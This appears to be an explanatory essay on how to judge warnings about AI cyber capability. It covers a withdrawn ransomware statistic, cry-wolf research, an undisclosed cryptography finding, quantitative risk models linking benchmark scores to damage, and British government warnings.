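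A listener's experience determines how likely a claim seems before they hear the warning. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence of a surprising claim than of a familiar one, but people often judge the evidence itself by whether they agree with its conclusion. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and the other that it did not. Each side thought the study that supported its view was better. A tester who has watched models fail may therefore criticize a good evaluation that a model passed for faults they would have overlooked if the model had failed.

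### The withdrawn ransomware paper

Professionals were right to reject one widely repeated warning. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025) is a working paper written in April for a cybersecurity group at MIT's Sloan School of Management. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk, and one of them had co-founded the company.

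The trade press reported the claim as fact. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) reported that the researchers had examined 2,800 incidents from 2023 and 2024 and found that AI had powered 80.83% of them. Sivesind wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Even if 2,800 randomly chosen attacks were classified perfectly, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points, so the two decimal places overstate the figure's precision.

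The main problem was how the paper classified attacks as AI-driven. Techzine's *Report on AI driven ransomware gave misleading picture* describes critics' complaints that the researchers did not make clear how they knew AI was involved, and that they cited malware projects that had been inactive for years. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who had tracked many of the groups, objected that the paper effectively counted an attack as AI-driven if the group behind it was known to use AI for anything.

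This method can be misleading. Suppose four gangs carry out 80 of 100 attacks, and each gang has used a chatbot once, to translate a ransom note. The method would count 80% of the attacks as AI-powered, although AI played a small part in only four.

Kevin Beaumont, who responds to cyberattacks for a living, compared the claim with what investigators find. *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him saying attackers get in through "the classics", such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after the criticism, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports, and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

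Practitioners' experience was a good guide here because the claim was about past attacks, many of which they had investigated, but it is less reliable for predicting what attackers will do next year. Beaumont also wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". A reader who took that as a prediction would have been less prepared for the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026, though reports of that rise cover more than ransomware.

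Withdrawing a paper also doesn't make people forget the number. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) had students read articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. At first the trustworthy sources changed more minds, but after four weeks the difference had disappeared. Someone who read about the ransomware paper in September might still remember "80%" but not where it came from.

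### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people take later warnings less seriously, though many people assume that they do. *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) describes laboratory experiments in which Breznitz threatened people with electric shocks and then cancelled the threat. When he repeated the threat, people were less afraid.

Studies of real disasters have found both strong and weak effects from false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of previous warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Dow and Cutter found in *Crying Wolf* (1998), a study of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in the same summer, that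 the false alarm for the first hurricane had little influence on whether residents left for the second.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but people in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they took shelter. Respondents also had little idea how many of their local warnings had been false. This could explain part of the disagreement between the studies, because people can't lose trust over false alarms they haven't noticed. People may also act differently during a warning than they report in a survey.

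It can be sensible to act on warnings that are usually false. As with checks on a model's work, this depends on how the time or money the precaution takes compares with the loss it could prevent. Sheltering from a tornado takes half an hour and may save a life, so a warning that is right one time in four is easily good enough. For a company, spending $20,000 to prevent a $500,000 break-in is worthwhile if the warning is right more than 4% of the time.

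The weather studies are only a rough guide to warnings about AI. Taking an old server offline may disrupt a business for months, so companies will tolerate fewer false alarms than people in the path of a tornado do. Security professionals also pay close attention to the track record of warnings, as the ransomware paper showed. Tornado warnings come from one weather service, while warnings about AI come from developers, vendors, universities and governments, and a false alarm from a vendor may or may not make people doubt a government institute.

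Warnings seem to be more credible when they include probabilities. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice they received. Adding the probability of frost led them to follow it more often and make better decisions.

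### A warning that nobody could check

The cryptography announcement of December 2026 is almost the opposite of the ransomware paper. It came from companies with an interest in seeming powerful, and outsiders could check even less of it, but there are good reasons to believe it.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They wrote that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards for newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

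Two rival companies reported similar discoveries, which is stronger evidence than one company's word, though they have similar interests and wrote the statement together. Both also acted on the warning at their own expense. They had planned to move their systems to the new standards several years from now, but will instead finish in the first half of 2027. This shows that they take the weaknesses seriously, though they may be overestimating them.

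The best evidence came from the US government, which had learned of the weaknesses from the companies. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on December 2, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The NSA makes and breaks codes, so it was well placed to spot a mistake before the government called for a faster move to the new standards.

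Even readers who accepted the finding had trouble judging how much it mattered. The three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day, the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

Both could be right. Someone can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a practical attack exists. That is a serious problem for a spy agency whose files must stay secret for 30 years, but not for a shopper whose card expires in three. Without the algorithms' names, most organisations can't tell which of their systems are at risk. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, concluded that a "cryptography apocalypse" was not imminent. Bitcoin's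 signatures rely on a kind of cryptography that the companies neither included nor ruled out. Its price rose about 3%, then lost that gain the same afternoon.

The companies had a good reason for secrecy, because publishing the methods would help attackers. But they could have made the claim easier to check later by publishing hashes of the findings, as Anthropic did with unfixed flaws in April. If the attacks are already practical, the companies could also, without revealing the method, solve a challenge set by outside cryptographers, though this would probably reveal which algorithm was weak.

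### How a test score becomes a risk estimate

Most warnings are about harm, which tests of a model don't measure. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to connect test results to harm. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, led the project. It produced risk models for nine kinds of attack, each defined by a type of attacker and target. One covers ransomware from attackers in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the most capable states.

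Such a model begins with the damage that attackers would do without AI. The researchers divide an attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimate the chance of completing them. They then multiply four factors:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The starting values come from records of past attacks and reports on criminal groups, and one expert reviews each model. The researchers then ask how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two benchmarks: Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software that companies had paid people to find.

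The table works through an imaginary ransomware model. The numbers are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With an AI that solves the chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack | 40 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 25 | 40 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $150 million |

The benchmark shows only that the AI can solve the tasks. Everything else in the last column is an expert's belief about what criminals would do with such an AI, how well it would work on real networks and how much victims would lose. Small disagreements can change the estimate a lot because its four figures are multiplied together. A second expert who put each figure 25% higher would estimate the damage at $366 million, 2.4 times as much.

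In a Delphi study of one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with confidence ranges, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts to produce estimates for all nine models. To combine the answers, a computer draws a possible value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

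The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. They also disagreed more when they imagined an AI that could solve harder tasks. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the people did and were more certain, especially about the most capable AI. That is a reason not to substitute them for human experts, since they differed most from people in the cases that matter most for a warning.

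In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI at the time increased the expected damage. But Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree with each other. For example, two people arguing about whether AI is "dangerous" may find that they agree on how likely it is to break into a system but not on how many criminals will use it.

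The method also avoids one of the errors that forecasters made, because the experts estimate what would follow if a model reached a given score rather than when it will reach it. They can still misjudge the transfer gap, and their estimates become less useful once models solve every task on the benchmarks. The best model had already solved most of Cybench by the end of 2025.

### Official warnings

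Governments have given some of the most urgent warnings. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance wrote (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

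How accurate the June warning looked depended on when people checked it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 22 that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. That was still the case on November 3. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in attacks that had begun in September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). A sceptic who called the warning a false alarm in October would therefore have judged too early, because the rise had begun before most observers could see it.

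It is hard to tell whether the warning came true, though, because the alliance did not say how to measure transformation, and "months" could mean three or 20. The November attacks used old weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Readers could disagree about whether the attacks were a transformation in speed and scale or more of the same.

The NCSC's formal assessments are easier to score because they use the British government's fixed scale for words of probability. "Unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%. In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged it "unlikely" that advanced attacks would be fully automated from start to finish by 2027, and said skilled attackers would need to stay involved.

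Zero Energy does not strictly contradict this, since the models attacked a simulation and had a head start inside it. But it shows that models could carry out much of such an attack by the end of 2026. Even if criminals do the same on a real network in 2027, that would not prove the assessment wrong, because events rated "unlikely" should happen about three times in ten. It would be evidence against the idea that the agency habitually exaggerates.

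Official headlines can also omit probabilities. In its November 2026 annual report, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that criminals or others would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. The headline of its news release, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, was that the UK was "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". This omitted both the specific kind of attack and the 10% to 20% chance that it would not happen.

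Messages from the same agency can also seem to conflict. In September an NCSC technology chief argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders. In November the agency's annual report predicted that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control the systems and can change them. Both may be true if attackers benefit first and defenders later, but a busy manager may remember only one of the messages.

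On the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Despite the title, its conclusions were cautious. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency warned against reading the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation". The NCSC considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks, especially those that did not meet basic standards. It did not say how large a proportion, and 2% would call for a very different response from 60%.

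There is a good case for urgent wording. The NCSC expects openly available models to reach comparable ability during 2027. The companies that most need to act may have to replace old systems first, which takes time and money. A mild warning may never reach the people who control the budget. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security firm Huntress, defending an earlier government letter to businesses as "an alarm bell". Huntress sells protection, so it benefits from alarm. But companies that waited for a visible rise in attacks would have had only weeks to prepare that autumn.

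The case against urgent wording is that it loses its effect with repetition and can hide what has changed. The NCSC advises organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch them within hours and prepare to recover, and it acknowledges that this advice is not new. A stronger title may not persuade an organisation that ignored the same advice last year. If every result "demands a response", managers can't tell which should change their plans.

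The agency could, however, recommend urgent action and still describe the evidence exactly. The most useful part of the December message was probably its specific warning that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date. A manager can quickly check whether this applies by looking up the date of the company's last analysis.

### What a checkable warning contains

A warning is checkable if a reader can find out what happened in the test and later see whether the prediction came true. The table shows what people might wrongly assume if any one part of the warning were missing.

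| Part of the warning | What a reader might assume without it |
|---|---|
| The model and version | Every AI product can do this |
| Whether safeguards were on | Anyone with an account can do it |
| The defences present | A security team tried to stop the model and failed |
| The success rate and number of attempts | The best run was typical |
| The typical cost and time | Only a rich attacker could afford it, or it takes minutes |
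| What nobody tested | The model can also do that, or has failed at it |
| A dated prediction with a probability | The warning can never turn out to be wrong |

All of this can fit into a short paragraph. For Zero Energy, it might read:

> GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, took over a simulated company network in 12 of 12 attempts. A typical attempt took 15 hours and cost $168. The network had automated defences but no security team, and the model started with some internal access. We did not test whether it could avoid detection or break in from outside. We think there is a 70% chance that, by the end of 2027, a model anyone can download will take over the same network in at least five of ten attempts.

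The prediction is invented. It is a more precise version of the NCSC's, and AISI could settle it by running the test again.

When the source can't publish the details, as with the cryptographic weaknesses, it can still publish the prompts or logs that are safe to share, set a date for releasing more, and name an outside body that has checked the details.

It is hard to tell from one prediction whether a source exaggerates, but a series of predictions can show it. If a source makes 20 separate predictions and gives each a 70% chance, about 14 should come true. If only seven do, the source was almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated forecaster would get seven or fewer right in only about one of every 800 such sets.
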